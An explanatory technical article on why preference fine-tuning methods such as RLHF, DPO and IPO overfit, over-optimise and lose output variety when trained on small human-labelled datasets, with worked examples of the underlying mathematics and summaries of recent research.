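# Overfitting and mode collapse in preference fine-tuning with small human-labelled datasets

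## How preference fine-tuning works and what can go wrong with few labels

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a generative model (a program that produces text, images, video, sound or movement) to make the outputs people prefer more probable. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and choose the one they like better, and developers train the model further on those choices. Developers usually do this last, after training the model on a very large body of general material and a smaller set of worked examples. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2 among the model families fine-tuned this way.

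Human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect, so developers often have few of them. A model trained on only a few thousand may memorise them, drift toward plain and safe outputs, repeat itself, or pick up the habits of the few people who made the comparisons. These problems come partly from having too little data and partly from the training objective, which would cause some of them with any amount of data. The effects of the two causes can look the same, and much of the difficulty of the subject lies in telling them apart.

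### From choices to rewards

A preference pair consists of two outputs for one prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. Raters are asked to choose rather than give a mark out of five because their scales differ from person to person and drift between sessions. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem for music, where taste makes the drift worse. Raters who only have to choose can judge both outputs on their own scale, but each choice carries at most one bit of information.

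To get from choices to something trainable, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It assigns each output a hidden score r, the reward, and makes the chance that A beats B depend on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every reward for a given prompt changes no predictions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on this property.

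### The route through a reward model

In the older of the two main routes, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Writing w for the preferred output and l for the rejected one, training minimises the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

where x is the prompt. The loss is small when the preferred output scores well above the other and large when the order is wrong.

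Reinforcement learning comes next. The generative model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability toward whatever scored well. The reward model is only reliable, though, on outputs resembling those that people compared. The objective therefore sets a price on moving away from the reference model, meaning the model as it stood before preference fine-tuning:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

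Here y is the model's output, p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to y, and p₀ is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p₀) over the trained model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β (beta) sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

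According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the KL penalty is meant to keep the model where the reward model is accurate and to prevent mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on a few kinds. *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows which part of the penalty serves each purpose by writing the KL divergence as a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The cross-entropy part penalises outputs that are improbable under the reference model, and the entropy part favours spreading probability over many outputs. The standard objective therefore already contains a term that favours variety, which makes the loss of variety under it more puzzling.

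The objective has an exact solution:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy gives each output the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible output, so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β makes the factor grow faster. If the reference model assigns two outputs the same probability and their rewards are one point apart, the optimal policy makes the better one 2.7 times as probable as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as probable at β = 0.1. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used 0.05 throughout. A value of β means little by itself, however, because its effect depends on its size relative to the spread of the rewards.

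### The direct route

DPO skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above so that the reward stands alone:

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every output the model could possibly produce. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the generative model itself:

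−log σ( β log [p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)] − β log [p(l | x) / p₀(l | x)] )

The first term inside the brackets measures how much more probable the preferred output has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected output. The margin is the first term minus the second. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by the probability, under the model's current implicit rewards, that the rejected output is the better one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

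Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred output and halved that of the rejected one. The implied chance of a correct choice is still only 53%, so the pair's gradient weight is still nearly half its maximum. The weight falls as the margin widens, but no finite margin brings the loss to zero, which matters a good deal when labels are few.

DPO needs less memory than the reinforcement-learning route, which makes it attractive to small teams with small datasets. Xiao and colleagues say it keeps two models in memory instead of four. However, its loss compares p with the reference model p₀ only on the two outputs in each pair, not on what the model would now generate by itself. Xiao and colleagues also cite tests in which DPO's implicit reward matched a separate reward model on familiar data but fell about 3% behind, on average, in five settings unlike the training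 data. This doesn't settle which route suits a small dataset, because a separate reward model can overfit too. Sheng and colleagues recommended DPO for human movement after their separate reward model overfit.

### Four failures

Overfitting here means fitting the training pairs in ways that don't hold for new prompts, outputs or annotators. In the simplest case, the model memorises the pairs, so it can rank them perfectly without doing any better on new ones. The usual sign is that loss on the training pairs falls toward zero while loss on held-out pairs rises. Sheng and colleagues saw this in their reward model.

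Loss of variety is the failure most users have seen. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* cites the common observation that ChatGPT seemed to have only a handful of jokes. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* adds the examples of "the Midjourney look" in pictures and chat models that steer unrhymed poems toward rhyme. It suggests the problem persists because the default output often gets better, and the loss shows only when someone compares many outputs.

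A third failure is drift toward simple, safe outputs that score well but please people less. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. After reinforcement learning, the speech model Seed-TTS spoke slowly and over-clearly, which made it sound less natural. Its rewards were automatic measures, including transcription error rate, so the case shows the mechanism but not that human labels cause it. Step-Audio, a voice assistant whose reward model drew partly on human ratings, began asking users to repeat themselves even when the recording was clear. Both are cases of over-optimisation, in which further training raises the learned score while true quality stalls or falls.

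A model can also learn the tastes its annotators happen to share, even if most users don't share them. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives each output a single reward, the same for everybody. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that this assumption tilts a model toward the majority of its annotators and away from minority views. In a small dataset, even the majority may be only three or four people. Developers sometimes choose similar annotators on purpose because they agree more often and so produce more consistent labels, but that agreement doesn't show what other people would have chosen.

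More data affects these four problems differently. Memorisation should decrease as the number of pairs grows. The influence of annotators' habits decreases only if the new pairs come from new people. Variety may not recover at all. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages. In one branch, a stage that used no preference pairs removed 38% of the original model's variety in meaning, and the later DPO stage removed a further 23% of the original, even with about 260,000 pairs. If a model becomes repetitive after training on 2,000 pairs, that is therefore weak evidence that 2,000 was too few.

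### Variety for one prompt and across prompts

A model's outputs can vary in two ways, and a model can lose one kind of variety while keeping most of the other. Kirk and colleagues define both using 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. Per-prompt variety is how much the 16 outputs for a prompt differ from one another, averaged over the prompts. Variety across prompts is how much 500 outputs, one from each prompt, differ from one another.

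A model that always tells the same joke about cats and the same joke about dogs has no per-prompt variety, but its output looks reasonably varied across prompts because the prompts differ. A house style such as the Midjourney look reduces variety across prompts, since it appears whatever the user asks for. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF cut per-prompt variety substantially and variety across prompts less.

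They scored each set of texts on three measures: the number of distinct word sequences, corrected for length; the distance in meaning between outputs, measured with a sentence-comparison model; and how often sentences from different outputs contradict rather than imply one another. Sixteen rephrasings of the same story can score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

### What counts as small

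A small dataset here means a few thousand pairs, sometimes a few hundred. The well-known text datasets are far larger. Xiao and colleagues list 169,352 entries for HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and 385,563 for Stanford Human Preferences, whose labels come from Reddit votes. There are large image datasets too. *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2, which records choices by users of an image-generating web application, and *HPSv3* (2025) reports 798,000 choices in HPDv2.

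The numbers drop by two orders of magnitude for sound and movement. Three of the four open music sets that Kim and colleagues pooled supplied fewer than 3,000 pairs each, and *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used about 300 human comparisons of speech. Reported totals can also overstate how many pairs have a usable preference. Sheng and colleagues report 3,528 movement pairs, but annotators skipped 1,312 of them, typically because both movements had failed, which leaves 2,216 with an actual choice. Some datasets in other media are no longer small, but the number of prompts and the number of annotators are limits separate from the number of pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes 64,390 video pairs, though only five annotators rated them, and Pick-a-Pic's pairs share 58,960 prompts, with about 14 pairs for each.

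Small preference datasets are common outside text. Audio takes longer to compare because listeners can't skim it. Some judgements need experts, and machine substitutes are unreliable. Huo and colleagues found that people called 55% of their detailed speech comparisons a tie, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 20%. For three-dimensional objects, *DreamCS* (2025) attributes the shortage to the resources needed to make and label good examples. For movement, even the recordings used to train the original model are scarce, because motion capture is expensive, and *MoDiPO* (2024) used synthetic preferences because no human set existed. There has also been little research. Broukhim and colleagues screened roughly 500 papers on audio and found 30 that applied preference learning. They also cite agreement between annotators of about 60% for music and 75% for text summaries, so a model probably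 learns less from a thousand music pairs than from a thousand text pairs.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these failures, and they support different conclusions. Mathematical results establish which outcomes an objective favours under stated assumptions, though real training may not reach them. Simulations replace human labellers with a known reward, which makes true quality measurable but the labels more consistent than real ones. Training experiments show what happened to particular models on particular preference pairs. Measurements of released models cover what people use but seldom isolate a cause. Studies of annotators show whose preferences the labels record. Trials of regularisation, meaning any restraint on training intended to reduce overfitting, show which remedies helped in the settings tested.

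## Theory: why a few labels can push a model too far

Preference datasets usually hold one label for each pair, or a few at most. If 70% of people would choose output A over output B and a developer asks one of them, the dataset records only which output that person chose. The pair then looks the same as one on which everybody agrees. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with such labels, the losing output has zero probability at the exact minimum of the DPO loss, however heavily β penalises movement away from the reference model.

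### How one label becomes certainty

Their argument begins with a general objective that covers both routes to preference fine-tuning:

maximise: average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here y is an output from the model in training, y′ is an output from the distribution that supplied the comparisons, and Ψ (psi) is any function that never decreases. Ψ determines how much the objective rewards an increase in q, the probability that y is preferred to y′. When the Bradley–Terry model holds and Ψ is the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), this objective has the same optimal model as RLHF and DPO.

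Log-odds rise without limit as a preference nears certainty. Moving from 50% to 90% adds 2.2, and moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, although the second change alters fewer than one choice in a hundred. At 100%, the log-odds are infinite, and so is the reward gap. The optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), so an infinite gap reduces the rejected output's probability to zero for any finite β. The KL penalty therefore constrains the policy less as preferences approach certainty.

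People disagree about many pairs, but a small sample of labels for one pair is often unanimous. If 70% of people prefer one response to the other, three labels all agree 37% of the time, and ten labels all agree 3% of the time. A pair with only one label always appears unanimous. So if the model treats every pair separately, a dataset can grow tenfold without easing the problem when each new label goes to a new pair.

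*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any β above zero, every minimum of the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every pair in the dataset if no output appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for every output. A larger β slows the growth of the margins but doesn't keep them finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues saw the same effect in a small simulation with three outputs and one comparison of each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO moved all the probability to the top-ranked output at every β they tried.

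A separate reward model has the same weakness. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three outputs whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The third output has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, its best-fitting reward is infinitely higher than the first output's, despite the 1,000 other comparisons, and reinforcement learning will settle on a worse output. But if the mix of comparisons stays fixed and labels keep arriving, the estimates converge on the true rewards. The infinite gap therefore comes from too little data, except where people really are unanimous.

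Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues still expected training with a separate reward model to be more robust in practice. Developers regularise reward models, which keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage can counteract them. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

### The same pair under DPO and IPO

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" proposes a remedy called identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO in which Ψ leaves the preference probability unchanged. An output's reward is then its probability of beating a random rival, which can't exceed 1. The IPO loss is written in terms of the log-ratio margin h, which is DPO's margin before multiplication by β.

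At the optimum of the new objective, h for any two outputs equals the difference between their chances of beating a random rival, divided by β. A natural loss is the squared distance between h and that target. Nobody knows those chances, but if both outputs come independently from the same distribution, a developer can use the observed label instead, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this substitution changes the average loss only by a constant. Each pair supplies two terms, one in each order: (h − 1/β)² and h². Their sum is smallest halfway between the two targets, so the loss for a pair reduces to

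(h − 1/(2β))²

DPO's loss, −log σ(βh), keeps falling as h grows. IPO's starts to rise again once h passes 1/(2β).

Suppose β is 0.1 and 70% of people prefer A to B. With unlimited labels, DPO's loss is smallest where σ(0.1h) = 0.7, which gives a margin h of about 8.5. With a single label in favour of A, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.31 at a margin of 10 to 0.007 at a margin of 50. At a margin of 50, A's probability relative to B's has grown by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. IPO's loss for the single label is smallest at a margin of 5. With many labels split 70 to 30, its targets of +5 and −5 average out to 2.

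| Labels on the pair | Best log-ratio margin, DPO | Best log-ratio margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, 70% for A | 8.5 | 2 |
| One, for A | no upper limit | 5 |
| One, for B | no lower limit | −5 |

β divides log-odds in DPO and a probability in IPO, so IPO's smaller numbers don't show that it is gentler. The useful comparison is within each method. After one label for A, IPO goes two and a half times as far as it should, and after one label for B it goes equally far in the wrong direction. But its errors are bounded and average out. If a network treats a hundred similar pairs alike, 70 targets of +5 and 30 of −5 bring it to their average of 2, which is the correct value.

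A finite margin can still be large. If A and B were the only outputs and the reference model gave each a probability of 50%, a margin of 5 would raise A to 99.3%. At β = 1, the single-label margin is 0.5 and A gets 62%. So β controls IPO's distance from the reference model, provided the developer sets it high enough. DPO's correct margin of 8.5 is itself a 4,800-fold shift toward A. This narrowing comes from the objective, so no number of labels would remove it. A finite target also doesn't rule out over-optimisation in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for both IPO and DPO.

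### How both outputs can lose probability

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can lower it while making both outputs less likely. Suppose the reference model gives each output in a pair a probability of 1%, and training cuts the preferred one to 0.1% and the rejected one to 0.001%. The difference rises from 0 to 4.6 and the loss falls, but the model now produces the preferred output a tenth as often. About 1.9 percentage points of probability have moved to outputs outside the pair.

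*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred outputs. The KL penalty in the original objective should discourage this, because it covers every output the model might produce. But it may not, because *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the outputs in the dataset. Under the weaker objective, if some output outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those of the two paired outputs, the best model gives each of the pair at most 37% of its probability under the reference model. Minimising the DPO loss doesn't determine which of the two objectives the model satisfies.

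In the setting that Fisch and colleagues analyse, the minima include models that put nearly all their probability on outputs absent from the dataset and almost none on the preferred ones. This is an unusual form of overfitting, because the model ranks every training pair correctly but hardly ever produces anything like the outputs people chose. IPO doesn't prevent this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three outputs in which annotators compare only the first two. The IPO loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but the third can have any share of the total.

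Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers to see where the probability goes. When they trained the small language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while versions of "Yes" became more likely. The shift was harmless in other cases, such as Llama-3-8B, which was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" and mostly moved probability to other spellings of "yes". Training with IPO produced similar shifts.

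The proposed explanation is geometric. A language model represents each word as a vector, and training on a pair moves the model along the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. Subtracting the vectors for "No" and "Never" removes most of what they share, and what remains can point toward "Yes". The more similarly the model represents the two outputs, the more the preferred one's probability tends to fall. This also happened with full-length outputs when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and removing the pairs with the most similar internal representations prevented the drop. A developer with few pairs may therefore get better results by discarding some of them.

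Displacement may also reduce variety. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises research on a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from almost every output to the one that was already most likely. If that output is a stock answer, the model will give it more often even though no annotator preferred it.

A common countermeasure is to add a supervised term that directly rewards the model for assigning probability to the preferred outputs. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a version of DPO with such a term kept the implicit reward of preferred outputs between −0.07 and +0.05, while the implicit reward of rejected outputs fell to −14.2, so almost all of the margin came from suppressing the rejected outputs. Razin and colleagues found that adding a supervised term was less effective than removing pairs whose two outputs are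 similar.

Some decline in the preferred outputs' probability can be useful. Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that a slightly lower probability tended to go with more varied outputs and better results on unfamiliar prompts. They suggest monitoring the model's probabilities for each next word, rather than the overall probability of the preferred outputs. The model has probably been pushed too far when its few likeliest next words hold a shrinking share of the total probability, or when that share is spread less evenly among them.

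### How far real training follows the argument

The infinite margin depends on having a separate parameter for every output and unlimited training time, and real training has neither. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its prompts, so an update on one pair also changes the margins on similar pairs. If annotators disagreed about those pairs, their labels push the margins in opposite directions, much as conflicting labels on a single pair would, and the margin can settle at a finite value. This protection weakens as the network becomes able to treat each pair separately. Fisch and colleagues think their simplified setting is closer to practice than it looks, because models have billions of parameters and are trained on far fewer pairs.

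Each pair's gradient weight shrinks as its margin grows, so the length of training matters. With β at 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of 10 and 0.007 at a margin of 50. A developer who stops after one or two passes through the data never gets near the infinite-margin limit. The limit is only a tendency, and it can't be used to predict how far a given model will go or how much its quality will suffer.

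Pipano and colleagues observed this tendency when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in probability in every later pass. They set β to 0.01, and at that value DPO's correct margin for a 70% preference is already 85.

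They also tested a new loss, SquaredPO, whose effective β increases for any output that loses probability. Its win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, and only 4.21% of the summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it. SquaredPO prevented the damage from extra training, but neither method did much better than the starting model. The win rates come from one model and one dataset, and the proof applies to exact optima rather than the course of training.

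Stopping training early can help, but it requires a reliable signal of when to stop. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, warn that loss on held-out pairs is only a rough guide. It measures how well the model ranks outputs from another source, while users care about the outputs the model writes.

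### What more labels guarantee

Learning theory gives upper limits on error that shrink as data accumulates. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove such a limit on the gap between the trained model and the best possible one. The limit shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples, so four times the data halves it. The proof depends on how much the trained model would change if a single training example were swapped. If it would change very little, the model can't have fitted that example too closely.

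The proof mainly assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and output, and that the training data covers more and more of those features as it grows. A bigger limitation for small datasets is that n counts prompts, and the true reward of every output is available during training. The result therefore covers the error from having too few prompts, but not the error from inferring rewards from a few human choices.

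*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on DPO's excess loss that takes the number of labelled pairs into account. The limit is a sum of several terms. One shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs. Another depends on how flexible the network is relative to the data, and a third on whether the network is large enough to express the right scores. The final term measures how far people's preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't shrink with more pairs or a larger network. For example, if 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, Bradley–Terry implies that 84% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 60%, no set of scores fits all three percentages.

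The bound guarantees little for a small dataset. With scores clipped to between −1 and 1, 2,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is 0.13. The conversion from loss to accuracy that Wills and colleagues give turns this into a possible shortfall of 51 percentage points from the best achievable accuracy, a guarantee that random guessing would meet. With 8,000 pairs the possible shortfall is still 36 points. Limits of this kind are usually far more pessimistic than what happens in training, so they are better evidence about how fast error falls than about how many pairs are enough.

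This guarantee also avoids the infinite margin by assumption, since it requires clipped scores and doesn't cover pairs on which people are unanimous. Accuracy here means how often training raises the preferred output's probability relative to the other's. Wills and colleagues point out that this accuracy can improve while the probabilities of both outputs fall.

### A correction to DPO with a proof

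Barla and colleagues attribute DPO's over-optimisation to how it handles uncertain estimates. DPO favours an output with a slightly higher estimated reward even when that estimate is based on much less evidence than the alternative's. Known guarantees for DPO therefore require data that covers every model that training might produce. Without that coverage, DPO can produce a worse model than one that the data covers well.

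Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO) gives an output high probability only if several models agree on it. The developer splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains one small add-on to the model on each, using a DPO loss modified to target slightly smaller margins and keep them within a fixed bound. PEPO then adjusts the resulting models' probabilities to a common scale and scores each possible output by the lowest one. If an unrepresentative label in one subset inflates an output's probability, the lower probabilities from the other models keep its score down. To generate an answer, the system takes an output from one model and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree, so answers take longer when the models disagree.

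Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can compete with a good model when the data covers only that model. The proof applies to a finite table with a separate entry for each prompt and output, so it doesn't extend to neural networks, which share parameters across prompts and outputs. Two earlier corrections, one using a different divergence penalty and the other adding a supervised term to DPO, have similar guarantees for broader classes of model. But they require knowing the distribution that produced the dataset's outputs, which developers don't know when those outputs came from someone else's proprietary model.

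In Barla and colleagues' experiments, PEPO consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also performed well at 34 billion. Splitting the data is a bigger drawback when pairs are scarce, since dividing 2,000 pairs among four models leaves each with 500. Independent tests of any new variant are also worth waiting for, because *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none beat the original once the analysis allowed for the number of tests.

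## Theory: why variety can fall even with plenty of labels

Unlimited labels and a reward model that reproduces people's preferences exactly would remove the estimation errors that come from small datasets, but the penalised objective could still favour a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer.

### Two answers and a perfect reward

Take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, which the reference model gives equally often, and suppose 60% of people prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), so the odds in the trained model are

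p(A) / p(B) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

At β = 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds of A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98% of the time. A smaller majority has the same effect at a lower β. If 51% of people prefer A, the model gives it 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

Low values of β are common. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1 in every experiment with its proposed method. Developers can't simply raise β, the paper explains, because a stronger penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, which fits people's preferences less well. Removing the penalty would be worse for variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the best model would then put all its probability on the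 single highest-scoring output, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The example is consistent with this proof, because a 98/2 split also keeps both probabilities above zero. So does the 60% majority with β = 0.01, but the model would then give B about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ answers, so users who wanted B would in practice never get it.

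Whether a 98/2 split is a fault depends on the prompt. If A is the correct answer to a factual question, a model should almost always give it. The split is a fault when both answers are good and people's tastes differ, as with stories, pictures or restaurant suggestions.

### Preference collapse

A real reference model seldom gives two answers equally often. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that a lopsided reference model distorts the result even at β = 1. If the reference model gives A 90% of the time and 60% of people prefer B, the optimal model at β = 1 still gives A 86% of the time. If the reference model never gives B, no finite reward can make the tuned model give it. They call the extreme case "preference collapse", where one side's preference has almost no effect on the model's answers. They stress that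 this can happen with a perfect reward, so overfitting isn't needed to explain it.

They add that a smaller β makes the distortion worse. That is true in the first example, where the reference model was even-handed, but not always when the reference model is lopsided. In the 90% example, the best model gives A 86% of the time at β = 1, 40% at about 0.16 and 14% at 0.1. Setting β to about 0.16 matches people's preferences for this pair, but other pairs would need other values, and a developer normally sets one β for all of them.

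To see how lopsided real models are, Xiao, Li and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference model. With both Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, one response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and so tends to shrink as the response gets longer. The effect of length weakens the result as evidence about variety. One short response can be vastly more probable than one particular long response even if the model writes long responses half the time, because there are so many possible long ones.

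Their remedy, preference matching, drops the reference model and rewards entropy instead:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − log p(y | x)

The average of −log p is the entropy of the model's outputs. Up to a constant, this objective is minus the KL divergence between p and a distribution proportional to exp(r). The best model therefore has that distribution, which gives any two outputs their Bradley–Terry odds. In the 60/40 example, it outputs A 60% of the time whatever the reference model does. Xiao, Li and colleagues prove that no other penalty of this general form reproduces the Bradley–Terry odds, apart from versions with extra terms that don't affect the optimum.

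Preference matching is equivalent to the standard objective with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every possible output the same probability. For text, almost all possible outputs are nonsense. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each next word is, and OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of 2,343, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. A conditional version avoids the problem by applying the entropy term only to outputs with high enough probability under the usual reference model and keeping the KL penalty for the rest.

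Xiao, Li and colleagues tested the conditional version on both models with three values of β and three probability thresholds. In all 18 settings, it matched the reward model's preferences better than standard RLHF did, and they highlight improvements of 29% and 41%. But its entropy was also lower in every setting. A model's preferences between two given responses can therefore move closer to the reward model's while its own responses become more predictable, so preference matching has not yet been shown to prevent the loss of variety.

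### Both directions of KL

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The standard penalty uses reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's outputs. Forward KL instead averages log(p₀/p) over the reference model's outputs. Textbooks often describe reverse KL as settling on one peak of a distribution and forward KL as covering all of them, which suggests that switching to forward KL would preserve variety.

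GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show why the fix may fail. The textbook contrast applies when a model is too simple to fit its target. A flexible model can fit a target with many peaks under either divergence, so the important question is whether the objective's optimum has many peaks in the first place. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

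p(y) = β · p₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Applying both formulas to the 60/40 example gives these shares for A and B:

| β | Reverse KL (standard) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 0.1 | 98 / 2 | 89 / 11 |
| 0.01 | practically 100 / 0 | 99 / 1 |

Forward KL narrows the outputs more slowly here, but it still removes nearly all the variety when β is small. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) treats the difference as more important and argues that alternative divergences are a neglected way to keep variety, though it studies training on answers that a program can check. The two positions are compatible if the divergence affects how much variety survives at a given β and the objective still favours narrower outputs.

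GX-Chen and colleagues identify two common situations in which the optimal policy puts most of its probability on a few outputs. One is when the KL penalty is weak and rewards differ. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better output more than 10⁴³ times as probable as another output that was equally likely under the reference model. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of the same strength gives the same ratio.

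The other situation is when two answers have equal rewards but the reference model favours one of them. If the reference model gives one good answer 15 times as often as another with the same reward, the optimal policy keeps that 15-to-1 ratio at every β.

To test this, they asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to choose 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both numbers equally. They tried several values of β, with repeated runs. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula explains only part of this, because an optimum that keeps the starting ratio can't explain the runs that settled on 2. Something in the training process must also have narrowed the outputs.

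*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way variety can fall when the network can't represent the optimum exactly. Suppose a varied model gives valid answers 95% of the time and a repetitive one does so 99% of the time, but the repetitive model's KL divergence from the reference model is 3 units larger. The repetitive model then scores higher on the penalised objective whenever the penalty weight β is below 0.04/3, or about 0.013. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse among similarly good outcomes to maximising average reward itself. Neither mechanism depends on a shortage of labels, though the two papers don't study preference pairs.

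GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the optimum itself is varied. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first sets a quality threshold. Among the outputs that pass it, MARA takes the one the reference model finds most probable, z, as an anchor. Every output y that passes then receives the reward

r(z) + β log [p₀(z) / p₀(y)]

The extra term offsets the low reference probability of rarer outputs, so the optimum gives every output above the threshold the same probability. In the 60/40 example, A and B would each get 50% if both passed. This deliberately ignores how strongly people prefer one good answer to another. It also relies on the reward model to separate good answers from bad ones, which is harder with few labels.

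Models trained with MARA still produced both numbers in many runs of the 1-or-2 task, but the results on open-ended chat prompts were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues counted how many distinct kinds of answer Qwen3-1.7B gave to a prompt. The average was 3.9 after training with RLOO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, 4.1 with MARA and reverse KL, and 4.6 with MARA and forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.25. Variety in meaning did not recover. It measured 0.220 before training, 0.192 after RLOO, and 0.186 and 0.193 after the two versions of MARA.

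### Where more examples do restore variety

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs, without preference labels. Ideally, the model's outputs would be exactly as varied as those of the source that supplied the examples, so any difference in variety comes from limited data, limited network capacity or incomplete training.

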